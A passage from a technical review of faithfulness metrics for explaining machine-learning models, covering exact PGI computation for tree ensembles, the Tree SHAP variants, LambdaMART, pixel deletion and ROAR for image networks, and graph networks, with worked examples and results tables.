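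Sampling error is also larger than on a smooth model, because each noisy copy returns either 0 or 1. With 100 copies and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.16\times0.84/100}\approx0.04$, about a quarter of the value, compared with about 8% on a nearly linear model.

The noise level can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model adds 1 to its output when feature $a$ is above 0.5 and 5 when feature $b$ is above 0.5, and the input being explained is $a=0.45$, $b=0.2$.

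| Standard deviation of the noise | PGI with $a$ perturbed | PGI with $b$ perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 1.91 |

Feature $a$ is close to its threshold but has a small effect, while $b$ is far from its threshold and has a large one. Feature $a$ therefore matters more for small measurement errors, and $b$ matters more when comparing very different inputs. Large ensembles have many thresholds, so their steps are usually smaller and closer together than in this example, but the feature ranking can still change with the amount of noise.

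### Computing the gap exactly

Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues removed the sampling error altogether. In *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models*, they replace the absolute change in PGI with its square:

$$\mathrm{PG}^2(x,S)=\mathbb{E}\big[(s(x')-s(x))^2\big]$$

Here $x'$ is the input with noise on the features in $S$. Averaging this over the top feature, the top two, and so on gives PGI squared, a score for a whole ranking.

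Changes in the output need to be squared, or replaced by their absolute values, before averaging because positive and negative changes can cancel. If a tree returns −1 below 0.3, 0 between 0.3 and 0.5, and 1 above 0.5, then noise around 0.4 changes the output by 0 on average, even though the feature matters. The absolute value is hard to compute exactly because the sign of the total change depends on which leaves the input reaches in all the trees at once, and 40 trees with 16 leaves each have about $10^{48}$ combinations of leaves. The square expands into products of two leaf values, so it requires only about 200,000 pairs of leaves.

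To see how this works, let $y_v$ be the value at leaf $v$, and let $X_v$ be 1 if the noisy input lands in that leaf and 0 otherwise. The model's output is the sum of $X_vy_v$ over all the leaves in all the trees. Writing $c$ for the original output $s(x)$ and expanding the square gives

$$\mathrm{PG}^2=c^2+\sum_u y_u(y_u-2c)\Pr[X_u=1]+\sum_{u\neq v}y_uy_v\Pr[X_u=X_v=1]$$

Only the probabilities are missing. The path to a leaf confines each feature on it to an interval. If the path requires $a<0.7$ and then $a\geq0.2$, for example, the input reaches the leaf only if $a$ is between 0.2 and 0.7. It reaches two leaves $u$ and $v$ in different trees only if every feature falls where their two intervals overlap. Call the ends of the overlap $l_q$ and $r_q$ for feature $q$, and let $F_q$ be the cumulative distribution of that feature's noise. Because the noise is independent across features, the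 probabilities multiply:

$$\Pr[X_u=X_v=1]=\prod_{q\in S}\big[F_q(r_q-x_q)-F_q(l_q-x_q)\big]$$

A feature without noise contributes a factor of 1 if its actual value lies in the overlap and 0 if not. Two leaves of the same tree never overlap, so their joint probability is 0.

Suppose one tree returns 1 when a feature is above 0.5, another returns −1 when it is above 0.6, and both otherwise return 0. The input is 0.4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The noisy input reaches the first tree's nonzero leaf with probability 0.159 and the second's with probability 0.023. Whenever it reaches the second, it also reaches the first, so the joint probability is 0.023. The formula counts the pair in both orders and gives 0.159 + 0.023 − 2 × 0.023 = 0.136. This is correct because the combined output is 1 only between 0.5 and 0.6, where the noisy input falls with probability 0.136.

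An ensemble with $n$ nodes has at most about $n^2$ pairs of leaves. Recomputing the intervals for each pair would multiply the time by the depth of the trees. The algorithm avoids this by moving through the trees one node at a time, so each step changes only one interval and therefore one factor. It takes time proportional to $n^2$ for one set of features, and to $n^2d$ to rank all $d$ features.

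The noise must be independent across features, but it need not be normal or have the same distribution for every feature. Independence is unrealistic when features are correlated. For example, independent noise on the latitude and longitude of a Californian house can put it in the sea. The experiments also need numerical features, so Gajewski and colleagues dropped a column recording proximity to the ocean. Finally, the score has to be a sum of leaf values. For a boosted classifier that sum is usually the log-odds, so the method is exact for log-odds but not for probabilities.

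Squaring the effects can change which feature ranks first. Suppose one feature changes the output by 1 in half of cases, and another changes it by 4 in a tenth of cases. The first has the larger average absolute effect (0.5 against 0.4), but the second has the larger average squared effect (1.6 against 0.5). Gajewski and colleagues consider the extra weight on large changes useful for concise explanations, but someone who cares about typical changes may not.

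### How much accuracy sampling loses

Gajewski and colleagues used the gradient boosting library XGBoost to train single trees and ensembles of up to 40 trees on three regression datasets. They gave random sampling the same running time as the exact algorithm and compared the results over 20,000 combinations of input and perturbed features. The errors below are total absolute errors divided by the total of the exact values, and the ranges cover noise levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 1 standard deviation.

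| Dataset | Records | Features | Predicted quantity | Error, single tree | Error, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Wine Quality | 1,599 | 11 | Quality score | 0.12–0.14 | 0.009–0.019 |
| California Housing | 20,640 | 8 | Median house value | 0.13–0.16 | 0.010–0.018 |
| Parkinson Telemonitoring | 5,875 | 17 | Severity of symptoms | 0.06–0.09 | 0.008–0.015 |

Sampling error is lower on the larger models because sampling uses more noisy copies, not because those models are easier to sample. Their exact calculation takes longer, which leaves time for 4,000 to 20,000 copies instead of 100 to 500. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of copies, so 100 copies on the larger wine model would give an error of roughly 12%, about the same as on the single tree.

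Quasi-random sampling, which spreads the noisy copies more evenly, cut the error on the larger models to between 0.001 and 0.004 in the same running time. That is accurate enough for almost any comparison of explanation methods. The exact algorithm is most useful for small models and as a check on sampling, because doubling the number of trees quadruples its running time but only doubles the time per sample.

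### A ranking built to win

An exact metric can also be used to generate explanations. Gajewski and colleagues rank features by starting with the one that has the highest squared gap on its own, then repeatedly adding the feature that most increases the gap in combination with those already chosen, until all are ranked. This greedy search guarantees the best choice only at the first step, because two features that matter little separately may matter a great deal together.

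The result differs considerably from a SHAP ranking. On the larger models, the two methods ranked the same feature first for 13% to 57% of inputs. They agreed more often when the noise was larger. This makes sense because SHAP replaces features with values from across the data, which resembles large noise more than small noise.

The table gives the average PGI squared on the larger wine model. Each greedy ranking was produced using one noise level and then tested at all three.

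| Ranking | Test with noise 0.1 | Test with noise 0.3 | Test with noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.221 |
| Greedy, noise 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.192 |
| Greedy, noise 0.3 | 0.022 | 0.078 | 0.266 |
| Greedy, noise 1 | 0.018 | 0.067 | 0.302 |

The best ranking in each column used the same noise as the test. SHAP beat a greedy ranking only once on this dataset, when the greedy ranking used noise of 0.1 and the test used noise of 1. The results on the other datasets were similar, except for a few cases on California Housing where the two noise levels were very different.

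Retraining the model without the top features gave the opposite result. Removing more important features should increase the retrained model's error more, and removing SHAP's top features led to a larger error than removing those of the greedy rankings in 26 of 27 comparisons across the three datasets. On the wine data, for example, removing the top feature gave an error of 0.670 for SHAP and between 0.621 and 0.667 for the greedy rankings.

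Neither result shows which ranking is more faithful. The greedy method scored higher on PGI squared, but it searches for rankings that maximise that quantity, so the result mainly shows that the search works and that SHAP does not maximise PGI squared. Retraining is independent of that search, but it measures how much information the features contain that a new model cannot recover from the others, and the original model may have used them differently.

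In a third test, Gajewski and colleagues kept the model and replaced the top features with random values from the test data. The greedy rankings with noise of 0.1 and 0.3 did better than SHAP on California Housing but showed no clear difference from it on the other two datasets. This test is hard to interpret because the error with SHAP's ranking fell on all three datasets as they randomised more features. Averaging the prediction over 100 random replacements may have pulled it towards the middle and prevented large errors.

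Similar circularity can arise even when no one designed the explanation for the metric. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost across 32 datasets. Feature ablation is a form of occlusion that replaces each feature with its mean. One of their metrics also perturbs features and checks whether the changes in output match the attributions, on a scale from −1 to 1. Feature ablation averaged between 0.79 and 0.99 on this metric, depending on how accurate the models were and whether their predictions were right. Kernel SHAP averaged between 0.21 and 0.57, and LIME between −0.10 and 0.50.

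Pereira and colleagues point out that feature ablation and this metric use similar perturbations. Feature ablation's advantage almost disappeared on a second metric, which removes features one by one in ranked order. For correctly classified records and models with an F1 score between 60% and 65%, feature ablation scored 0.517, LIME 0.523 and Kernel SHAP 0.527, where lower is better.

LIME's low scores may be partly due to flat regions, where the ensemble's output does not change. Pereira and colleagues used a narrow neighbourhood, with a kernel width of 0.1, and suggest that such neighbourhoods can contain too little information about the model. If most nearby samples reach the same leaves as the original input, they get the same output, which leaves LIME little variation to fit. Pereira and colleagues combined results for the three kinds of model, so their results do not show whether LIME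 did worse on trees than on logistic regression.

### Two versions of Tree SHAP

The SHAP rankings in the comparison with the greedy method came from Tree SHAP, which has two rules for removing features. The interventional version fills in missing features with values from a set of background records and runs the tree as usual. The path-dependent version needs no background records. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that took it.

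*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the choice matters. A model has two features, each either low or high, and returns 10 if they match and −5 otherwise. Of 2,500 records, 500 have both features low, 1,500 have both high, and 250 have each of the mixed combinations. The input to explain has both features low, so the model returns 10.

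Trees A and B both compute this function, but tree A splits on feature 1 first and tree B splits on feature 2 first. The table shows the expected output when the calculation uses only some of the features, followed by the resulting SHAP values.

| Version | No features | Feature 1 only | Feature 2 only | Both | SHAP value of 1 | SHAP value of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either tree | 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
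| Path-dependent, tree A | 7 | 5 | −0.5 | 10 | 4.25 | −1.25 |
| Path-dependent, tree B | 7 | −0.5 | 5 | 10 | −1.25 | 4.25 |

In tree A, an input with a low feature 1 goes down a branch where 500 of the 750 records also have a low feature 2, so the expected output is (500 × 10 − 250 × 5)/750 = 5. When only feature 2 is known, the first split is on the missing feature 1. The calculation weights the two branches by their total record counts, 750 and 1,750, even though a low feature 2 makes a low feature 1 more likely. This gives −0.5. The path-dependent version therefore accounts for the correlation in only one direction. Accounting for it in both directions would give 1.5 for each feature, the same as the interventional values.

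A ranking metric such as AOPC could easily miss this error. If the evaluator removes a feature by averaging over its values in the data, removing either feature takes the output from 10 to −0.5. AOPC is then the same whichever feature is ranked first, although one of the path-dependent values has the wrong sign.

Although training produces only one tree, an equivalent tree can still be relevant because training could easily have produced it instead. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives an example of two equivalent trees whose first splits are almost equally good by the usual training criteria. The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP gives them different top features for at least 27% of the data.

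Liu and colleagues prove that the path-dependent values need not approach the interventional ones even with unlimited records. For an XGBoost model of California house prices, they found that the average effect of latitude on its own was $93,530 with the background records and $53,530 with the path-dependent weights, 43% less. On some other datasets the differences were only a few per cent. Sarpong and Commey write that the two versions differ whenever features are correlated. However, the versions agree if every tree has only one split, because no tree then combines two features.

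Users may not know which version they are using. According to Liu and colleagues, XGBoost and LightGBM, another gradient boosting library, use the path-dependent version. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* reports that the separate SHAP software uses the interventional version by default. The path-dependent version is faster because the interventional version's running time grows with the number of background records. The SHAP documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 records. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, FastPD, reduces the running time by processing the background records once and reusing the results for every explanation.

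*Beyond TreeSHAP* (2024) recommends choosing between the interventional and path-dependent versions according to the application. The interventional version is better for testing faithfulness because a perturbation metric depends only on the model's inputs and outputs, and the explanation should too. Gajewski and colleagues used the path-dependent version, so their comparison is weaker evidence about SHAP in general than it appears.

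### Six methods on trees

*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) compares six explanation methods on decision trees and random forests: LIME, another local surrogate method, three versions of SHAP (Kernel, Sampling and Tree), and Tree Interpreter. Tree Interpreter follows the input's path through each tree and credits each feature with the changes in the average prediction at the splits that use it.

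The experiment used 24 synthetic datasets with two features each. In half of them, the label depended on both features through an exclusive-or rule, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. In the other half, it depended only on the first feature. The correlation between the features ranged from 0 to 1, and up to half of the labels were flipped at random.

No method matched the intended importances on average. LIME and the other surrogate method gave too much importance to the irrelevant feature, and Tree Interpreter was the most sensitive to flipped labels. The three versions of SHAP gave very similar explanations, but these were the furthest from the intended importances. Ayad and colleagues recommend against the surrogate methods when there are irrelevant features and against Tree Interpreter when the labels are noisy. They suggest Sampling or Tree SHAP when speed matters.

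The intended importances come from the rule that generated the data, but the trained tree may have learned a different rule. Ayad and colleagues gave both features an importance of 1 when the label depended only on the first and the two were perfectly correlated. When no labels were flipped, their decision tree never used the second feature, so an explanation that correctly gave it no importance would have lost points.

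The problem is worse when half of the labels are flipped, because there is nothing to learn. In one such dataset, the tree relied entirely on the second feature, although the rule used only the first. A faithful explanation of that tree must name the second feature. The study therefore shows how well the methods recover a rule from noisy data, and SHAP's distance from the intended values is not evidence that it misdescribes the trees.

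The disagreements between methods do not depend on this ground truth. Ayad and colleagues also explained random forests on four real datasets. On Adult Income, Kernel and Sampling SHAP ranked the same ten features highest, in the same order. On German Credit, LIME shared only six of its top ten features with the SHAP methods. Someone explaining a credit decision with LIME could easily give different reasons than someone using SHAP.

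### Ranking search results

LambdaMART is a form of gradient boosting that ranks search results by scoring each document's relevance to a query. In *Local Point-Wise Explanations of LambdaMART*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström explained the scores of individual documents on three public datasets with 46, 137 and 699 features. They compared LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance with random attributions and with LIRME and EXS, two variants of LIME designed for ranking. EXS has three versions that define relevance differently.

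The table shows which method did best on each measure. Completeness measures the effect of replacing the most important features with their averages, and validity measures the effect of replacing the least important ones. (The paper's text swaps these two definitions, but its graphs and the direction of its scores fit the version given here.) Path frequency compares the attribution with how often each feature appears on the document's path through the trees.

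| Measure | MQ2008 | Web10K | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | SHAP | Permutation | LIME |
| Validity | Permutation | Permutation | Permutation |
| Path frequency | SHAP | Permutation | Permutation |
| Infidelity | EXS | LIRME | EXS |
| "Fidelity" | Random | LIRME | Random |

No method was best on every measure, and Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues conclude that faithful explanation of LambdaMART has no simple solution. Part of the disagreement comes from how they define the measures. They define fidelity as the squared difference between the model's score and the sum of the attributions, each multiplied by its feature value, and they treat a high value as good, although a large error should count against an explanation. If low values are good, random attributions come last on MQ2008 and Yahoo instead of first.

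The infidelity results are also doubtful. The original metric multiplies the attribution by the change in the input, but this version multiplies it by the altered input, so even the exact weights of a linear model would generally have a nonzero error. The success of LIRME and EXS on this measure is therefore weak evidence that methods designed for ranking are more faithful.

Permutation importance has a built-in advantage on validity and completeness because it replaces feature values and records the change in score, much as these tests do. On Yahoo, replacing the features it ranked lowest had no effect, giving it a validity score of exactly 0, compared with 7.1 for SHAP and 63 for random attributions. The model probably never used many of the 699 features, and permutation importance gives an unused feature exactly zero. This makes it useful for ruling features out.

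Path frequency comes directly from the trees, which makes it appealing as a ground truth, but it ignores the size of a feature's effect. Like path-dependent Tree SHAP, it can also differ between trees that compute the same function.

### Forests and neural networks

In *Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks*, Harris and Grzes asked whether the two kinds of model make their predictions for the same reasons. They explained the forests' predictions by counting how often each feature appeared on the relevant paths. For networks, they used the size of the gradient and layerwise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the units that contributed to it.

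On simulated data with one important feature, the forest explanations always ranked that feature first, and the gradient usually did. Relevance propagation often failed to identify it. In another simulation, where importance increased steadily from one feature to the next, relevance propagation improved with more data and more hidden units. Its failures in the first simulation may therefore have come partly from what the networks had learned.

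When the labels were random, the forest explanations gave particular features high importance, while the network explanations spread importance almost evenly. Harris and Grzes count this against the forests. But a tree trained on random labels still has to split on some features, and a faithful explanation should show which ones the tree used. The even spread for the networks is also an average over 100 explanations, so it could hide individual explanations that each gave high importance to different features.

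Agreement between forest and network explanations varied across five real datasets. Alcohol content ranked high for both forests and networks on white wine, and most methods agreed on the main features for abalone, where all the models were only about 55% accurate. On a glaucoma dataset with 66 features and 170 records, the overall correlation between forest and network explanations was low. Most of the disagreement was over the order of features that hardly mattered, and the correlation rose considerably when Harris and Grzes compared only the top five features.

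The study explained forests by path frequency and networks by gradients or relevance propagation, so it cannot separate differences between the models from differences between the explanation methods. A forest and a network that computed the same function could still have received different explanations. Running Kernel SHAP on both, with the same background records and output scale, would remove that ambiguity.

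## Neural networks for images and graphs

A photograph contains tens of thousands of pixels, and a network that classifies it rarely depends on any one of them. Evaluators therefore remove many pixels at a time, which soon produces images unlike any in the training data. If the score then falls, the explanation may have found the right pixels, or the network may just handle unfamiliar images badly. Networks that classify graphs, such as molecules, raise a similar problem because deleting a connection changes the structure of the input.

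### Deleting and inserting pixels

Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "elephant", and an attribution method has given every pixel a number. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest number to the lowest.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a reference value, such as grey.
3. Run the network on the altered picture and record the probability of "elephant".
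4. Replace the next few per cent, repeat, and take the area under the curve of recorded probabilities.

In the deletion test, a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test restores the pixels in the same order to an image made entirely of reference values, and a larger area is better.

Restoring the top 10% of pixels gives the same picture as removing the bottom 90%. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats insertion as deletion that starts with the lowest-ranked pixels. The two tests still differ when the evaluator stops early. Gevaert and colleagues remove at most 15% of the pixels to limit damage to the image, so they test on nearly complete pictures, while an insertion test that stops at 15% uses nearly empty ones.

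Both tests are still widely used. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explanation method directly on them, which gives the method the same kind of built-in advantage as the greedy tree rankings in the previous section.

### Grey, blurred and inpainted patches

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) notes that the reference image, the way of applying it and the step size together determine which series of pictures the network receives. In the elephant photograph, a grey patch may leave the animal's grey flank almost unchanged. Blurring the flank keeps its colour and rough shape, while an inpainting program might paint grass over the elephant. The network may respond differently to each picture, even though the explanation is the same.

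| Fill | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | Simple and repeatable | Hardly changes pixels that were already average, and leaves sharp edges |
| Random noise | Destroys the original content | Adds even more artificial fine detail |
| Blur | Adds few sharp edges | Leaves some of the information in place |
| Inpainting | Produces a plausible picture | Depends on what a second model decides to paint |

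Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) note in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that removal rules range from simple mean replacement to inpainting.

Gevaert and colleagues measured how much the choice of fill affects deletion and insertion scores on ImageNet photographs. For deletion, the rank correlation between scores was 0.87 for average colour and blur, 0.85 for average colour and noise, and 0.75 for blur and noise. For insertion, the correlations were 0.89, 0.54 and 0.60 in the same order. They conclude that different fills generally give redundant information. That is reasonable for deletion but too strong for insertion, where the fill probably matters more because it covers most of the picture. They also cite Tomsett and colleagues (2020), who found that replacing pixels with noise instead of zeros changed the scores greatly.

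### The out-of-distribution objection

A network learns from ordinary pictures, so its output for a picture with many pixels greyed out may reveal little about how it classified the original. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this problem with ResNet-50, a common image network. It classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was therefore still in the pictures, but the original network could not use it.

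Deleting or blurring random pixels can change an image's predicted class even when most of the content is still visible, as Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) show with examples in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*.

The strangeness of the pictures can change the ranking of methods because the damage depends on where the removed pixels lie. An explanation that marks scattered pixels leaves many small holes, while one that marks a compact region leaves one large hole. The scattered explanation may score better only because many small holes disturb the network more. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tried to separate these effects by comparing attribution-based masks with random ones. It concluded that an evaluator cannot change how isolated the pixels are, how many there are, or whether they cover the object or the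 background without also changing something else.

More natural fills do not fully remove the problem. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, filled in the removed pixels with a simple inpainting algorithm. Removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered the output fastest at first, but the fall then stalled. The review treats the early fall as an adversarial example, a small change that fools a network.

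### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They rank the pixels of every training and test picture with the method under evaluation and replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They then train a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Because the new network was trained on pictures with replaced pixels, a larger fall in accuracy means a better ranking.

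The study tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Food 101 (dishes) and Birdsnap (bird species). It also included the reverse test, which keeps the top pixels and replaces the rest. In all, the researchers made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Two controls did not use the network: a random ranking and a filter that marks edges.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Lower is better in the first three columns of figures, and higher is better in the last.

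| Ranking | ImageNet, top 90% removed | Food 101, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, only top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 | 37.24 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 | 44.81 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 | 57.51 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 | 62.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 | 62.64 |
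| Squared SmoothGrad | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 | 55.32 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 | 55.03 |

When 90% of the pixels were removed, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (which blocks negative gradients as they pass back through the network) all did worse than random. Plain SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants, Squared SmoothGrad (which squares the gradients before averaging them) and VarGrad (which takes their variance), did far better than random.

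The last column complicates the finding, because keeping only the 10% of pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest preserved nearly all the accuracy on Birdsnap (62.64%, against 37.24% for random pixels). The most likely reason is that Hooker and colleagues ranked the basic methods' attributions by signed value, so removing the "top" 90% left the pixels with the most negative values, which can matter just as much to the network. Squaring the attributions before ranking them removes the sign, and this alone made all three basic methods slightly better than random. The finding therefore partly reflects the use of signed rankings, but removing the sign does not fully explain the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, whose gains were much larger.

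The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class. If an explanation marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a grey bird-shaped hole, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the outline. Accuracy then stays high, so a good explanation scores badly. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) credits *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) with identifying this leak. Random holes don't reveal an object's outline, which may have helped the random ranking in Hooker and colleagues' comparison. However, accuracy still collapsed with Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, even though they seemed to remove whole objects.

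### A retrained network is a different network

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one being explained. They argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, the pixels were either unimportant or duplicated elsewhere in the image.

They defend retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 features:

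$$x=\frac{az}{10}+d\,\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label depends on the sign of $z$. Only four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four of the 16 features contain $z$, while all 16 share the much larger noise $\eta$. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed features according to what they call the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 features without $z$ first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until those 12 features were gone. They conclude that a bad ranking wrongly scores well when the model is not retrained.

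The model's weights suggest the opposite. With enough data, least squares gives weights proportional to

$$a-\frac{a\cdot d}{|d|^2+0.01}\,d$$

The 12 features therefore get nonzero weights unless $a\cdot d$ is zero. The model uses them to cancel the shared noise, so removing them damages the model.

In a smaller example, let the three features be $z/10+\eta$, $\eta$ and $\eta$, where $z$ and $\eta$ are both standard normal. A model that subtracts the average of the last two features from the first recovers $z/10$ exactly, so it is always right. Setting the third feature to zero changes the result to $z/10+\eta/2$, and accuracy falls to 56%. A retrained model subtracts only the second feature from the first and is always right again. ROAR would therefore rate the third feature as unimportant, although the original model relied on it.

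Gevaert and colleagues exclude ROAR from their comparison because, they say, it measures which pixels are informative in the data, whereas an attribution is supposed to describe one particular model. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) objects both to ordinary deletion, which uses inputs unlike those the deployed model receives, and to retraining, which uses a different model.

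### Fine-tuning once on random holes

Zheng and colleagues try to get the benefit of retraining with less training. They train a copy of the original network a little further on images with random holes, so that it adapts to missing pixels. The holes do not depend on any explanation, so their shape cannot reveal the class, and the same copy can be used to evaluate every explanation method.

The test then removes a random part of the region the explanation marks, but never more than the share of the picture removed during fine-tuning. For example, if fine-tuning removed up to 1,000 pixels from each picture and an explanation marks 4,000, the test removes at most 1,000 pixels, even if the evaluator planned to remove half of the marked region. A matching test removes pixels outside the marked region. Both tests record the change in accuracy, not in probability.

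To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues took an established explanation method and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its output with noise. More noise should make the explanation worse, so they knew the correct order of the six versions. The table shows how well each test recovered this order on two sets of small photographs when the evaluator removed the top-ranked pixels. A value of 1 means the correct order and −1 the reverse. GradCAM builds a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network.

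| Dataset and method | Plain removal | ROAR | Random partial removal | Fine-tuning and random partial removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, GradCAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR both gave higher scores to noisier GradCAM explanations. For plain removal, this is consistent with the out-of-distribution objection, because noise scatters the removed pixels. ROAR retrains the model on the altered images, so its failure must have another cause, such as information leaking through the shape of the removed regions.

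In three of the four cases, removing a random part of the marked region was enough, and fine-tuning did not improve the result further. When the evaluator kept the top pixels and removed the others, all four tests recovered the correct order in every case, so the remedy was needed only for tests that remove the top pixels.

The check assumes that the established method is good, since adding noise to a bad explanation may not make it worse. The fine-tuned copy also differs from the original network, though less than a network trained from scratch does.

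### Filling the holes with another object

Cohen and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and improve how the masked parts of an image are filled in. They divide the image into patches and mask between 10% and 50% of it, starting with the patches ranked highest in the explanation. Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, then fills the masked area with the classifier's second-ranked class. For example, if the classifier ranked "elephant" first and "rhinoceros" second, the area is filled with rhinoceros, and the explanation passes if the classifier now predicts "rhinoceros". A change to "jigsaw puzzle", which ordinary deletion can produce, does not count.

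They judged each test by how far it separated real explanation methods from a random ranking, after putting the scores on a common scale:

| Fill | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Inpainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All three are convolutional networks, which build their output from small neighbourhoods of pixels. On a vision transformer, which compares patches across the whole picture, inpainting was about as good as blur and average colour. Cohen and colleagues take this to mean that transformers handle unusual inputs better.

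The fill also changed which method ranked first. On the convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first with the three older fills, while GradCAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, ranked first with inpainting. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad benefits because the pixels it selects are scattered, so replacing them does more accidental damage to the image.

Some explanation methods may really be close to random, so a large distance from random doesn't prove that a metric is good. Cohen and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between the top-ranked explanations when the metrics disagreed. The participants overwhelmingly preferred the ones ranked highest using inpainting, but their choices measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

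The test is also partly circular, because a method can score higher for being consistent with itself. When the class changes as intended, the test runs the same explanation method again on the new picture and raises the score if the method now marks the painted patches.

Stable Diffusion can't paint every ImageNet class, and Cohen and colleagues' criterion left 661 of the 1,000 for ResNet-50 and VGG. They replaced at most 50% of each picture because the program often adds a second object when the gap is larger. The test therefore shows whether changing the marked region can turn one class into another, which is narrower than showing that the original prediction depended on that region.

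*Beyond Output Faithfulness* notes that deletion and insertion do not constrain how the network arrives at its output. Even with a better fill, an image with only the top pixels restored could get the right class through a different internal computation from the original image.

### Whether the metrics agree

Gevaert and colleagues compared metrics across 14 attribution methods and eight image datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. Most metrics correlated weakly with one another. The main exceptions were pairs of metrics that applied the same test from opposite ends of the ranking, which were largely redundant.

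For a given method, their correlations measure whether the images on which it scored well under one metric were also those on which it scored well under another. Even when this correlation is low, the metrics may still agree about which method is best on average.

*DocXEval* (2026) tested whether faithfulness metrics agree with one another for models that analyse documents. AOPC, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation ranked the explanation methods similarly. Neither infidelity nor monotonicity correlated with any other metric. These two also could not reliably distinguish between explanation methods, so their lack of agreement may be due to noise rather than a difference in what they measure.

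The choice of dataset can reverse a comparison even when the metric stays the same. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepLIFT, which traces the difference from a reference input back through the network, with DeepSHAP, a slower method based on it. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of images for most metrics. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images for almost all metrics. Gevaert and colleagues recommend testing methods on the data they will be used on.

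*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) states that deletion and insertion curves are not directly comparable between models whose probabilities are calibrated differently, and normalises the area under each curve before comparing models. The problem described earlier with overconfident classifiers also arises for images.

### Graph networks

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers, and each layer updates that list using the lists of the node's neighbours. After three layers, a node has information from nodes up to three steps away. The network can classify a single node or the whole graph. An explanation is usually a subgraph, which makes it a rationale in the sense used for text.

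Evaluators can remove part of a graph in several ways. In a molecular graph, they can set an atom's features to zero but keep its bonds, so the atom still passes messages. They can also delete a bond, which stops messages from crossing it and may leave an impossible molecule. *GInX-Eval* (2023) reports the further criticism that removal tests favour parts of the graph that are far from the baseline value replacing them.

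Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that the common metrics differ in what they change and how they measure the response. These four test whether the explanation is sufficient:

| Metric | Change outside the explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | Set all features to zero | Difference between the two sets of class probabilities |
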